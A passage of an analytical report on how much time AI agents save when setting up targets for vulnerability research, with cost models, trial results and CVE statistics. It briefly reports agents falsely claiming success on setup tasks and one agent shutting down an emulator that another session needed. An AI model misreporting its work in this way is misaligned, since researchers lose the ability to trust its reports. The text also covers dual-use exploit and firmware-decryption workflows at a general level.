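The researcher loses little time when the agent admits that it has failed. The agent could give up on five projects out of six and still save the researcher a little time on average. One undetected wrong environment wastes 14 extra days, which cancels the savings from more than two successful projects. The day spent checking therefore saves time overall if it prevents such a loss more than once in 14 projects. It probably does, given how much Zhou and colleagues found that setup tools overstate their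 success.

People build wrong copies too, so a fair comparison would subtract their error rate from the agent's. The table also leaves out the worst case, in which the researcher never notices that the copy is wrong and reports that the target has no serious bugs.

### Timings from practitioners

Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports the time taken by a project that began with setup. On March 29, 2026, the firm had Claude work on a known flaw in the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. The project ran from 9:45 a.m. to 5:00 p.m., which Calif rounds up to about eight hours. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the researcher was away from the keyboard for much of the day.

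The project went on to produce a working exploit, so these hours cover much more than setup. The setup consisted of a virtual machine with a vulnerable version of FreeBSD, its network file server, the login service the test required, and remote debugging so that Claude could read the kernel's crash records. Calif doesn't say how long the setup took.

The firm also published the 44 prompts from the session, which show what steering involves. The researcher first asked for a Docker container, but a container shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in FreeBSD's kernel needed a virtual machine. When Claude started compiling something, the researcher asked why it wasn't testing the real module inside FreeBSD, and why it didn't just install the vulnerable version named in the advisory. Each question took seconds to type and may have prevented hours of work on the wrong copy, but only because somebody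 was reading the output then. Claude also shut down an old emulator, and the researcher had to warn it not to touch another that a separate session was using. Researchers who prepare several targets on one computer can expect this kind of conflict.

Calif's timing shows that one person can go from a public advisory to a finished test machine, and continue well past that point, within a working day. It doesn't show how much time Claude saved, because nobody did the same job by hand, and it doesn't include the researcher's hours or the cost.

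Some targets need almost no setup, so there is little setup time to save. In *Discovering a 0-Day in Zero Day*, Lam (2026) describes a first day at Calif, spent on the reverse engineering tool radare2. The setup was downloading the source code and starting Claude Code. Lam installed Claude Code at 10:18 a.m., had found a vulnerability by 11:24 and had a working demonstration by 11:48. Reporting the bug, writing a fix and getting the maintainers to accept it took until 5:00 p.m., even though radare2's maintainers respond unusually fast.

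Faster setup would have made almost no difference to that day. Lam concludes that the bottleneck is now understanding a bug well enough to fix it properly. Claude's first patch fixed the vulnerability but also removed special characters from legitimate function names, and Lam had to push it to find a better solution. A better test build did help earlier in the day. Claude was investigating a suspected leak of secret data until Lam suggested building radare2 with AddressSanitizer, which showed that the program had only failed to free some memory.

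Agents may save the most time when the setup needs an expert. Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware, and a researcher can't unpack it without working out how the device decrypts it. In *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, the security firm Bishop Fox gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an encrypted image for a SonicWall network appliance. Claude analyzed the appliance's programs and decrypted the image. Bishop Fox estimates that Claude needed a few lightly supervised sessions for a task that had taken a senior researcher several days.

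This comparison favors Claude. A Bishop Fox researcher had already solved the problem, so everyone except Claude knew that a solution existed. The task would have been impossible without a decrypted file system from another version of the appliance, which Bishop Fox supplied. The firm argues that a real researcher would have one too, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to get it.

Claude also needed help when it was stuck. It kept trying and failing to recreate part of the appliance's software until a person suggested running the original software instead. Later it needed a hint about a decryption setting. Bishop Fox compares the work to mentoring someone who has a senior researcher's knowledge but can't tell when to change approach. An agent like that can run all night without making progress, so leaving it alone may save a researcher hours of attention but delay the result by a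 day. The firm doesn't say how long the sessions were or how much time passed between them.

The three accounts are good evidence that agents can do these jobs, but we can't use them to work out the average time saved. All three describe work that succeeded, and failed attempts are much less likely to be published. Calif and Bishop Fox also sell security services, so impressive results help their business. The figures for manual work are rough. Bishop Fox gives only "several days", and Lam estimates that one test file, which Claude made in under 30 minutes, would have taken at least a few hours by hand.

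### Why a 27-hour task isn't 27 hours saved

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is expressed in hours but does not estimate time saved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked, most of them in software. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

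METR calculates a time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then having a model attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 27 hours. The 27 hours is the person's working time, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster.

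Giving an agent a setup job that takes 27 hours by hand shortens a project by less than 27 hours. Suppose a researcher spends two hours steering the agent and two checking its work. If the agent fails half the time and the researcher then does the job by hand, the average is four hours plus half of 27, or 17.5 hours. The average saving is therefore 9.5 hours, provided the checks catch every failure.

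In a note published by METR (2026) in January, one of the method's main authors similarly argues that converting a time horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the task themselves. He or she adds that some tasks aren't worth automating until the success rate reaches 98% or more, especially when the results are hard to verify. A longer horizon may also help less than it seems to, because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

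METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its testers usually don't know the code they are working on. This matters less for setup, because a researcher who picks an unfamiliar target doesn't know the code either. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the number of hours.

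METR's results are still relevant to setup, which is largely a software task whose results a script can test. They suggest agents will soon handle longer and harder builds. Checking whether the copy is right may improve more slowly, because it takes more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. If checking does improve more slowly, the day of steering in the 20-day example will shrink before the day of checking does.

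### What controlled trials have found

The best evidence on time saved comes from trials that randomly assign which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. Most of these trials concern ordinary programming. In an early one, developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were 55.8% more productive at writing a small web server, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Later field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% increase in completed tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers accounted for most of that gain, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

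In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects. They took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had made them 20% more productive, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (2026). The models are now old, and the developers knew the code well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about an agent building an unfamiliar target today. The wrong estimates are more relevant, because if experienced developers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, practitioners' impressions of the time they saved aren't reliable either.

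METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

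METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Setup is often tedious work of this kind, so the trial may have missed it.

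Some participants also had trouble recording their time, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. The trial measured time per task, and it's unclear how much of the time an agent was running should count as time the developer spent on the task.

Surveys and company data avoid some of these problems but have their own weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. The survey also concerned the value of work, which can rise without any project finishing sooner.

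*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. This wasn't a controlled trial, so AI may not have caused all of the growth, but the data fit the view that labor moves from doing the work to checking it.

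#### Trials in security

Security trials are fewer and smaller. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 48 people analyze two compiled programs, one with help from a language model and one without. They scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. Novices scored about twice as high per minute with the model, while experts showed no significant change. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, and participants used older models, such as GPT-4o, as assistants inside an analysis tool. The result is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

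Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten people with the highest scores per minute. These three models took an average of 10.5 minutes on one program and 11.1 on the other, while the people took 75.0 and 46.6. That makes the models 7.2 and 4.2 times faster than people selected partly for speed. The figures cover only the three most successful models. They also compare a model's running time with a person's working time, and leave out the time needed to check the model's answers.

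In a small pilot study reported in *Helpful or Harmful* (2026), people repaired vulnerabilities in an average of 13.8 minutes with a language model and 15.6 minutes without one. Their repairs passed a similar share of security tests, 50% with the model and 44% without. Participants said the 20-minute limit was often too short without the model, so the limit may have hidden part of the difference in time. The researchers were mainly testing their procedure before a larger study.

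None of these trials isolates setup labor. In both studies of compiled programs, the researchers gave participants a working analysis tool with the program ready to open, and did not let them run the program. In the repair study, the researchers supplied the web application in which participants worked. METR's developers mostly worked on projects they already knew, and presumably had working builds of them. Huang and colleagues did time setup, but on only three Python projects, and they did not measure what happened afterward.

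### A trial that isolates setup

A better trial would give experienced vulnerability researchers the same targets under three conditions. Some would do the setup by hand, with ordinary scripts and web searches but no language model. Others could use an agent. The rest would receive copies that experts had already built and checked. The difference in calendar time between the first and third conditions is the most that any setup agent could save, and the second would show how much of that time today's agents save.

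The testers would choose the targets and assign the conditions at random, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI best. They should also pay well and keep the sessions short, as METR suggests, to stop people from dropping out. If someone abandons a target, the testers should count it as a failure, because leaving it out would make the harder condition look faster.

Timing would start when the researcher receives the target's name and version, and the setup phase would end when they declare the copy ready. A hidden script would then check the copy's version, libraries and sanitizer without revealing the result. All researchers, including those with faulty copies, would go on to look for bugs, so that the trial includes the time lost to mistakes they don't notice.

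Screen recordings would show how many hours each person spent on the target, even if they switched to other work while the agent ran. The testers would take the agent's running time from its logs and record dates and costs separately. In a second round, each researcher would prepare four targets at once, to see whether the waiting disappears, as in the example, or people lose the saved time by switching between targets.

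The number of targets needed depends on how much setup times vary. Suppose their standard deviation is one on a natural-log scale, so that a fairly slow setup takes about 2.7 times as long as a typical one. The testers would then need about 33 targets in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an agent that halves setup time. If the length of whole projects varied as much, detecting a reduction from 20 days to 14 would take about 125 projects in each condition, or roughly 2,500 working days for the manual group alone. Timing setup on all the targets and following only some of them through to the end of the bug search would be more practical.

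## Whether cheaper setup changes which targets are studied

A researcher who saves a week on setup can finish the project early or spend the week on a target that used to take too long to prepare. Some people have already used agents to examine software that almost nobody had studied. But most published findings made with AI still come from popular open-source projects, and nobody has counted which targets researchers choose.

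### When a target is worth the time

Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues (2020), in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, suggest that teams choose targets by estimating the profit from each one:

P = (L × V) − (T × S)

L is the likelihood of success and V is its value, so L × V is the expected benefit. T is the time the team expects to spend, and S is the skill level the work requires. The formula has no fixed units, but we can treat S as the cost of a day's work, which is higher for an expert than for a beginner. V can be money, safer products or a researcher's reputation.

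Suppose a common office printer has an expected benefit of 12. Studying it takes ten days, seven of them for setup, and each day costs 2. The profit is 12 − 20 = −8, so the researcher does not study it. If an agent removes the seven days of setup, the profit rises to 12 − 6 = +6. Saving five days would also be enough, because the printer is worth studying if it takes less than six days in total.

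A rare printer might take just as long but have an expected benefit of only 4, because few people own one. Removing the setup raises its profit from −16 to −2, so it still isn't worth studying. It would be worth studying only if the remaining three days of work also became shorter or easier. If an agent let a beginner do that work at a cost of 1 per day, the profit would be +1.

| Target | Benefit (L × V) | Days by hand | Profit | Days with an agent | Profit |
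|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common printer | 12 | 10 | −8 | 3 | +6 |
| Rare printer | 4 | 10 | −16 | 3 | −2 |
| Browser | 60 | 20 | +20 | 19 | +22 |

A positive profit isn't enough to get a target studied either, because nobody has time to study every worthwhile target. The browser in the table gains little from the agent, since its developers already provide a good build. Its profit of 22 is still much higher than the common printer's, but it takes 19 days of work. In 18 days, the researcher could study six such printers for a total profit of 36. That total assumes that six such printers exist and that the sixth printer flaw is worth as much as the first. Many researchers might also prefer one browser bug to six printer bugs for the prestige, as Ptacek's account suggests.

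### A test of many targets against two

Nosco and colleagues, who worked for the US military and the National Security Agency, tested whether a team finds more bugs by studying a few targets closely or trying many briefly. In November 2019, they divided 12 people from US Cyber Command into two teams of six. About half of the applicants had less than a year of hacking experience.

All the targets came from a four-year-old release of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. With the "depth-first" strategy, a team studied only two programs, a remote login server and a web server, that both accept network connections by default. With the "breadth-first" strategy, a team could pick from about 1,000 other OpenWrt packages, and the team leader encouraged people to choose targets they could finish in two hours and to give up quickly on the rest. Each team used one strategy for four working days,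 then switched to the other. The researchers ran every harness three times for 24 hours each and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses written | Bugs found in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, two targets (first week) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, about 1,000 targets (second week) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, about 1,000 targets (first week) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, two targets (second week) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

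With the breadth-first strategy, the teams wrote about five times as many harnesses and found about 11 times as many bugs. The combined result was statistically significant (p = 0.002, against a threshold of 0.020). The three separate comparisons, one within each team and one between the teams in the first week, had p-values of 0.032 to 0.038, so none was significant on its own.

A thousand packages contain more bugs than two programs, and many of the packages were easier to test. Nosco and colleagues accept this and say it is the reason to search widely. A more serious limitation is that they counted bugs without scoring how much each one mattered. A flaw in a service that runs on every OpenWrt router could be worth more than a dozen flaws in optional packages. The breadth-first search did find several bugs that write outside a program's memory, which are often serious, and the depth-first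 search found none. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trying many easy targets produces more bugs per week, but weaker evidence about the value of those bugs.

### Agents in the novices' place

In the breadth-first strategy, novices do the first round of setup. They get a program to build, write a simple harness, and package both so others can run them. If they get stuck, they write down what they learned and pass the target to a more experienced colleague. Much neglected software fits the examples Nosco and colleagues give of targets that novices should drop, which include real-time operating systems on niche hardware, programs that need a live exchange of network messages, and software with a custom build process or complicated configuration.

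Agents can already do most of this first round and get past some obstacles that would stop a novice. One agent, for example, recreated an old multithreading library for SILT, which is work for an experienced programmer. Agents are worse at giving up when an attempt fails. FirmCure made fruitless repairs to the XR500, and agents in DeployBench falsely reported success. A team that uses agents this way should set a spending limit for each target, check the results separately, and record failures for whoever tries next.

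Harnesses that are easy to build also create work for experts. When Nosco and colleagues used the breadth-first strategy on later projects, one application produced thousands of crashes, and they had no good way to sort through them while also preparing new targets. Agents working on a thousand programs at once would make this much worse. Teams could also lose a way to train novices, since the strategy was partly meant to let them learn by doing simple setup and reading how their colleagues solved the harder cases.

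The closest published example of a breadth-first search by agents is a project on Windows drivers. In *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days*, ydinkin explains that the project's two researchers wanted to study "targets no one has ever looked at". They collected 1,654 third-party drivers, ranked them by how much of their code an attacker could reach, and had agents analyze 202. The agents reported 521 possible vulnerabilities in 158 files. The researchers confirmed 15 by hand and reported them to eight vendors. They estimate that about 60% of the findings rated critical or high were false or impractical to exploit.

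The project cost about $600, or $3 per driver, not counting the researchers' several weeks of work. Even at that price, they left out drivers with complex setups, much as Nosco and colleagues told their novices to do.

Setup also mattered less at the start of this project than at the end. The agents first read a reconstruction of each driver's source code, so the drivers didn't have to run. To confirm a finding, they had to load the driver on a virtual Windows machine, and some drivers wouldn't start without a USB or PCIe device that the researchers didn't own. The researchers used language models to imitate enough of each device for its driver to start. Once more than 100 findings were waiting, imitating devices became the slowest step. The researchers could choose these targets because the agents could read the code with little effort, but setup then limited how many findings they could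 confirm.

*Automating Zero-Day Discovery in Windows Kernel Drivers with LangChain DeepAgents* describes a similar project by a hobbyist, certifiedrehman, who spent a long weekend and $100 of spare cloud credit building a system that scans thousands of drivers. On its first large run, the system flagged a previously unknown flaw in an ASUS driver.

### Other signs of a change

Some people who work on devices say agents made a project possible. Babcock, who wrote the blog post about three flaws in a TP-Link router, says the infrastructure for running its firmware on an ordinary computer made the research practical. The OrangeCon talk abstract *0days on a Shoestring* (2026) describes an engineer who had put several side projects aside until coding agents improved, and then, in a few months, built a partly automatic system for finding flaws in consumer network devices. These are examples of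 individuals changing what they work on, but they don't show how common such changes are.

A test by the security company Claroty is weaker evidence. Its researchers had already found five vulnerabilities in the TCIV-3+, a Zenitel video intercom for secure buildings. They then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same update file, which anyone could download from Zenitel's website. Claude unpacked the file system within about a minute. It found the web server, saw that the program was compressed, installed a tool to decompress it, and loaded the result into Ghidra, a program for analyzing compiled code. It finished its report after six and a half minutes. Claroty had already reported most of the vulnerabilities Claude found, although the technical details had never been public.

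The agent was much faster than the manual analysis, which had taken several hours. But the researchers had chosen this intercom without an agent, and several hours of work wasn't too much for them. They had also connected Claude to Ghidra, written detailed instructions, and told it to start with the web service. Claude only read the code, so the test didn't cover getting the intercom to run.

In *Exploring AI in Firmware Analysis* (2025), a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, researcher Vlad Babkin says that understanding a large program by reading it may take a few days, but if you can get it running, you may see what it does in a few minutes, though less completely. The guest, Matt Brown, connects Claude Code to a device's serial console, a wired connection that shows the device's messages and sometimes accepts commands. In one project, Claude sent data to the device over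 the network, read the resulting errors on the console, and adjusted the data until the device accepted it.

If agents can get copies of more devices running, researchers should be able to tell sooner whether a device is worth studying at length. That could change which devices they choose, even if the full study takes as long as before. But Eclypsium's speakers and Brown describe a better way of working and don't report moving to different targets. The speakers were already studying firmware, and Brown had a physical device and someone to connect the wires.

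Forescout, which sells tools for monitoring connected devices, has announced a change of direction. In 2026, its researchers used agents to find four new vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, software that shows the login page on many public Wi-Fi networks. They had missed one of the four when they examined the program by hand. In another set of results, an analysis tool narrowed 72 alerts to six. The researchers then gave an agent a running copy of OpenNDS that it could attack and restart, and these tests removed four of the six.

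Forescout's researchers chose OpenNDS because they had studied it before and knew what an agent should find. They now plan to use agents to revisit their earlier work on network software, industrial equipment and medical devices, and to assess new types of device more quickly. Revisiting earlier work would deepen research on familiar targets, so only the assessments of new types of device would widen the range of targets, and Forescout hasn't published results from those.

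Language models may change which targets researchers choose even if setup takes as long as before. PentesterLab (2026) discusses a project in which Quentin Kaiser obtained access to a Netgear cable modem's hardware and prepared the debugging tools by hand, then had an agent find and exploit flaws in the modem. PentesterLab argues that the first stage remains difficult to automate, but that an agent can take over the repetitive work that follows, such as rebuilding firmware, waiting for restarts and reconnecting the debugger. Handing over this work reduces T in the formula, just as faster setup would, and could make a device worth studying even if setup still takes a week.

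### What the published counts show

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026, more than four times the monthly average for 2025. Not all of the growth in reported vulnerabilities comes from AI, since monthly counts had already begun to rise faster in October 2022, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*.

A higher total could mean that researchers study more products or that they find more flaws in the same ones. Epoch AI can't tell which, because it gives separate figures only for 21 large vendors and open-source organizations and doesn't sort the rest by product type. Eclypsium counted 1,051 CVEs from 12 makers of computing infrastructure in August 2026. This is closer to a count by product type, but we would need the same count from earlier years to see a change.

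The best-known increases in CVE counts are in familiar products. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reported in May that CVEs had risen 563% from a year earlier for Google's Chrome browser, 157% for Mozilla and 170% for the Apache Software Foundation. Companies often use AI to examine their own main products. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), for example, announces 16 new vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins.

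Garrity also reports better evidence of a wider search. CVEs issued through GitHub had risen by 476%, and GitHub said no project accounted for more than about 7% of the volume, so much of the growth must be outside the few most famous projects. But Garrity doesn't say how many of these projects had never had a CVE before, and a small open-source library may be easy to build even if nobody has examined it.

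By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's program had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Anthropic has named only some of these projects, because it keeps the details private while maintainers have time to make a fix. Four projects account for nearly half of the 95 CVEs on its public list: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote desktop program FreeRDP, the office suite LibreOffice and the network analyzer Wireshark. The list also includes the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, OpenSSL and a few more specialized projects, such as open62541, a communication library for industrial equipment.

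This concentration doesn't show that setup limits what Anthropic can study. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the program looks at widely used open-source software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company studies closed-source software only with permission. It would therefore avoid most commercial printers and routers even if an agent could set them up in a minute. Trail of Bits also works on open source in its project with OpenAI, which has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases.

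Researchers may also stay with popular software because it still contains plenty of bugs. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug bounty company HackerOne, describe a way to estimate how many remain in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. Suppose one team finds 80 bugs, which the developers fix, and a second team then makes an equal effort and finds 60. The second search found 75% as many, so each search probably catches about a quarter of the bugs that are left. The original 80 would then be a quarter of the total, which gives an estimate of 320. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ bugs, the estimate is:

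N = n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂)

If, hypothetically, an AI system finds 800 bugs in one search and 720 more in a second, the estimated total is 8,000, assuming every bug is equally easy to find. The first search usually catches the easier bugs, so the true total may be higher. This calculation shows why better agents might not push researchers toward neglected targets. If a second search of a browser finds almost as many bugs as the first, another search is still likely to succeed, and browser bugs remain more valuable than printer bugs.

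### Costs that remain after setup

An agent can prepare a target, but the researcher may still have to pay for hardware. In *TP-Link Tapo C200*, evilsocket (2025) studied a camera that costs less than €20, and advised beginners to buy the cheapest one they can find. A hospital scanner or factory controller can cost thousands of times as much. Testing 20 devices at once multiplies the hardware cost, and each device needs power, a network connection and a way to be restarted after a crash.

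A researcher without the device needs its firmware, which the maker may encrypt or give only to customers. Claroty expects these barriers to protect some products for a while, but not permanently. In the Bishop Fox test with encrypted SonicWall firmware, the agent recovered the key because a copy of the appliance's software contained the secrets it needed. Other makers may keep their keys in a chip that a researcher can't easily read. A license for commercial software may also cost more than the whole study, as it does for some embedded compilers.

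The law can be another obstacle. Rules differ between countries, and a product's license may prohibit reverse engineering. Testing a copy at home usually carries much less legal risk than testing someone else's equipment, but a company may still threaten to sue. A researcher may need a lawyer's advice to know whether the project is allowed, and building the target faster doesn't reduce the cost of that advice.

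Model access costs less for simple work. Forescout spent less than $0.70 on all its test tasks with DeepSeek 3.2, an open model. The best models cost more, and their makers may restrict security work. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks, though an older OpenAI model had helped with similar ones a year earlier. Companies may offer more capable models to approved researchers, but that doesn't help hobbyists who can't get approval.

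The researcher then has to report any vulnerabilities they find, and somebody has to fix them. Several vendors in the driver project rejected reports that included video evidence. Others acknowledged the flaw but said the product had reached end of life. After more than 90 days, only one of the 15 reports had led to a fix and a CVE, both from Fujitsu. Forescout says some of its disclosures have taken more than a year. Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported, or about 12%, although maintainers had received some of those reports only recently.

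Some devices will never be fixed. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes taking over a Netgear router and a home security box whose makers had stopped releasing updates. The researchers did this for a competition devoted to old hardware, which gave the findings a value they might not otherwise have had.

These factors can make a target not worth studying even when it is easy to set up. The common printer in the earlier example had a profit of +6 after the agent removed the setup work. If buying the printer costs the equivalent of 3, and reporting its flaws and discussing them with the maker takes the equivalent of another 5, the profit falls to −2. If the maker then refuses to fix anything, the findings are also worth less.

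The same target may be worth studying for a hospital chain that owns a thousand of these printers. The chain already has one to test, and even if the maker never responds, it can act on the results by replacing the printers or moving them to a separate network. Cheaper setup might therefore change the choices of large owners more than those of independent researchers.

### Attackers and devices that rarely get updates

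Attackers can use the same agents, and they don't have to report a flaw, wait for a vendor or limit themselves to products they have permission to test. Provos (2026) says in *The day after the zero-days* that auditing a piece of software with an openly available model costs from tens to a few hundred dollars. At that price, a defender can examine every library in a product, but Provos thinks defenders should assume that any motivated attacker can too.

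The value of a flaw also differs between researchers and attackers. If a device will never get an update, a researcher who wants the flaw fixed gains little by finding it, but the flaw is more valuable to an attacker because it will keep working for as long as people use the device. A flaw in the rare printer from the earlier example might be worth 4 to a researcher and 12 to a criminal who wants a foothold in the offices that own one. After three days of work at a cost of 2 per day, the researcher would lose 2 and the criminal would gain 6.

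There isn't yet much evidence that attackers have changed their targets in this way. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) linked 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. The number of CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose only 10%. However, evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, and the figures can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

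Attackers already target neglected devices. VulnCheck lists Totolink, Tenda, D-Link and Netgear among the makers of network devices with newly exploited vulnerabilities. Agents have emulated devices from all four companies, so attackers should be able to prepare more of them at low cost. In a March report, Forescout found that routers had overtaken computers as the riskiest type of device and had about a third of the most critical vulnerabilities.

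More research will do little for owners who don't install updates. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a report that found software makers were fixing more vulnerabilities in each release but weren't releasing updates more often. A company that installs every update gets the extra fixes with little extra work, but a factory that has never updated its equipment gets none, and anyone who reads the published fixes can learn where that equipment is vulnerable.

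Owners of such equipment need protection that doesn't depend on knowing about each bug. Forescout recommends starting with a complete list of devices, because many organizations don't know what is connected to their networks. They can then replace unsupported products and keep the rest off the public internet. Provos recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, since an attacker who breaks into a machine usually has to download more software to do serious damage. This can help protect a camera or printer behind a firewall, but not the router that connects a home to the internet, so the owner of an unsupported router should replace it.

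Researchers who find a flaw in an abandoned product have to decide how much to publish. Details help owners recognize the danger but also save attackers the work of finding the flaw. The driver researchers published a fingerprint of each file they had analyzed, in a form that lets people check the drivers on their own computers but doesn't help attackers look up and download the vulnerable ones. Because the drivers carry valid signatures, an attacker who already has administrator access can install one on almost any Windows computer, even one that has never had the hardware, and use its flaw to reach the kernel.

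### Data that would show a shift

To find out whether choices are changing, someone would need to record the targets that researchers start on, including those they abandon and those in which they find nothing. CVE counts omit both. A group of security firms and independent researchers could keep a shared register and publish only totals, so that nobody has to reveal a current project. For each target, researchers would record the type of product, how they obtained it, how long setup took, whether an agent did the setup and why they chose the target. The reason matters because a target chosen at a customer's request isn't evidence that researchers' own preferences have changed.

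The most useful figure would be the share of targets that nobody had publicly studied before. Testers could check each target for earlier CVEs, published research and existing fuzzing harnesses. If the share rose from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 target choices from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if each team tends to choose similar targets. They should leave out companies that test their own products, because those companies rarely choose among different vendors' products.

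Existing records could provide a rougher answer sooner. Epoch AI or another group could sort CVEs by product type and count how many products receive their first CVE each month. They would have to allow for changes in reporting. Linux, for instance, began issuing its own CVEs in 2024 and soon added thousands for ordinary bug fixes, so the increase did not come from new interest in Linux.

Even a clear shift toward neglected products could have several causes, so the register should also record how hard each target would be to set up by hand. If easier setup is the cause, the largest increase should be among products that need old compilers, unusual hardware or complicated services. If the main cause is that agents make code easier to read, the increase should be largest among programs that anyone can download and decompile, like the Windows drivers. An experiment could separate these explanations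 more directly by offering randomly selected teams free, ready-to-run copies of neglected devices and comparing how often those teams and the others choose to study those devices.
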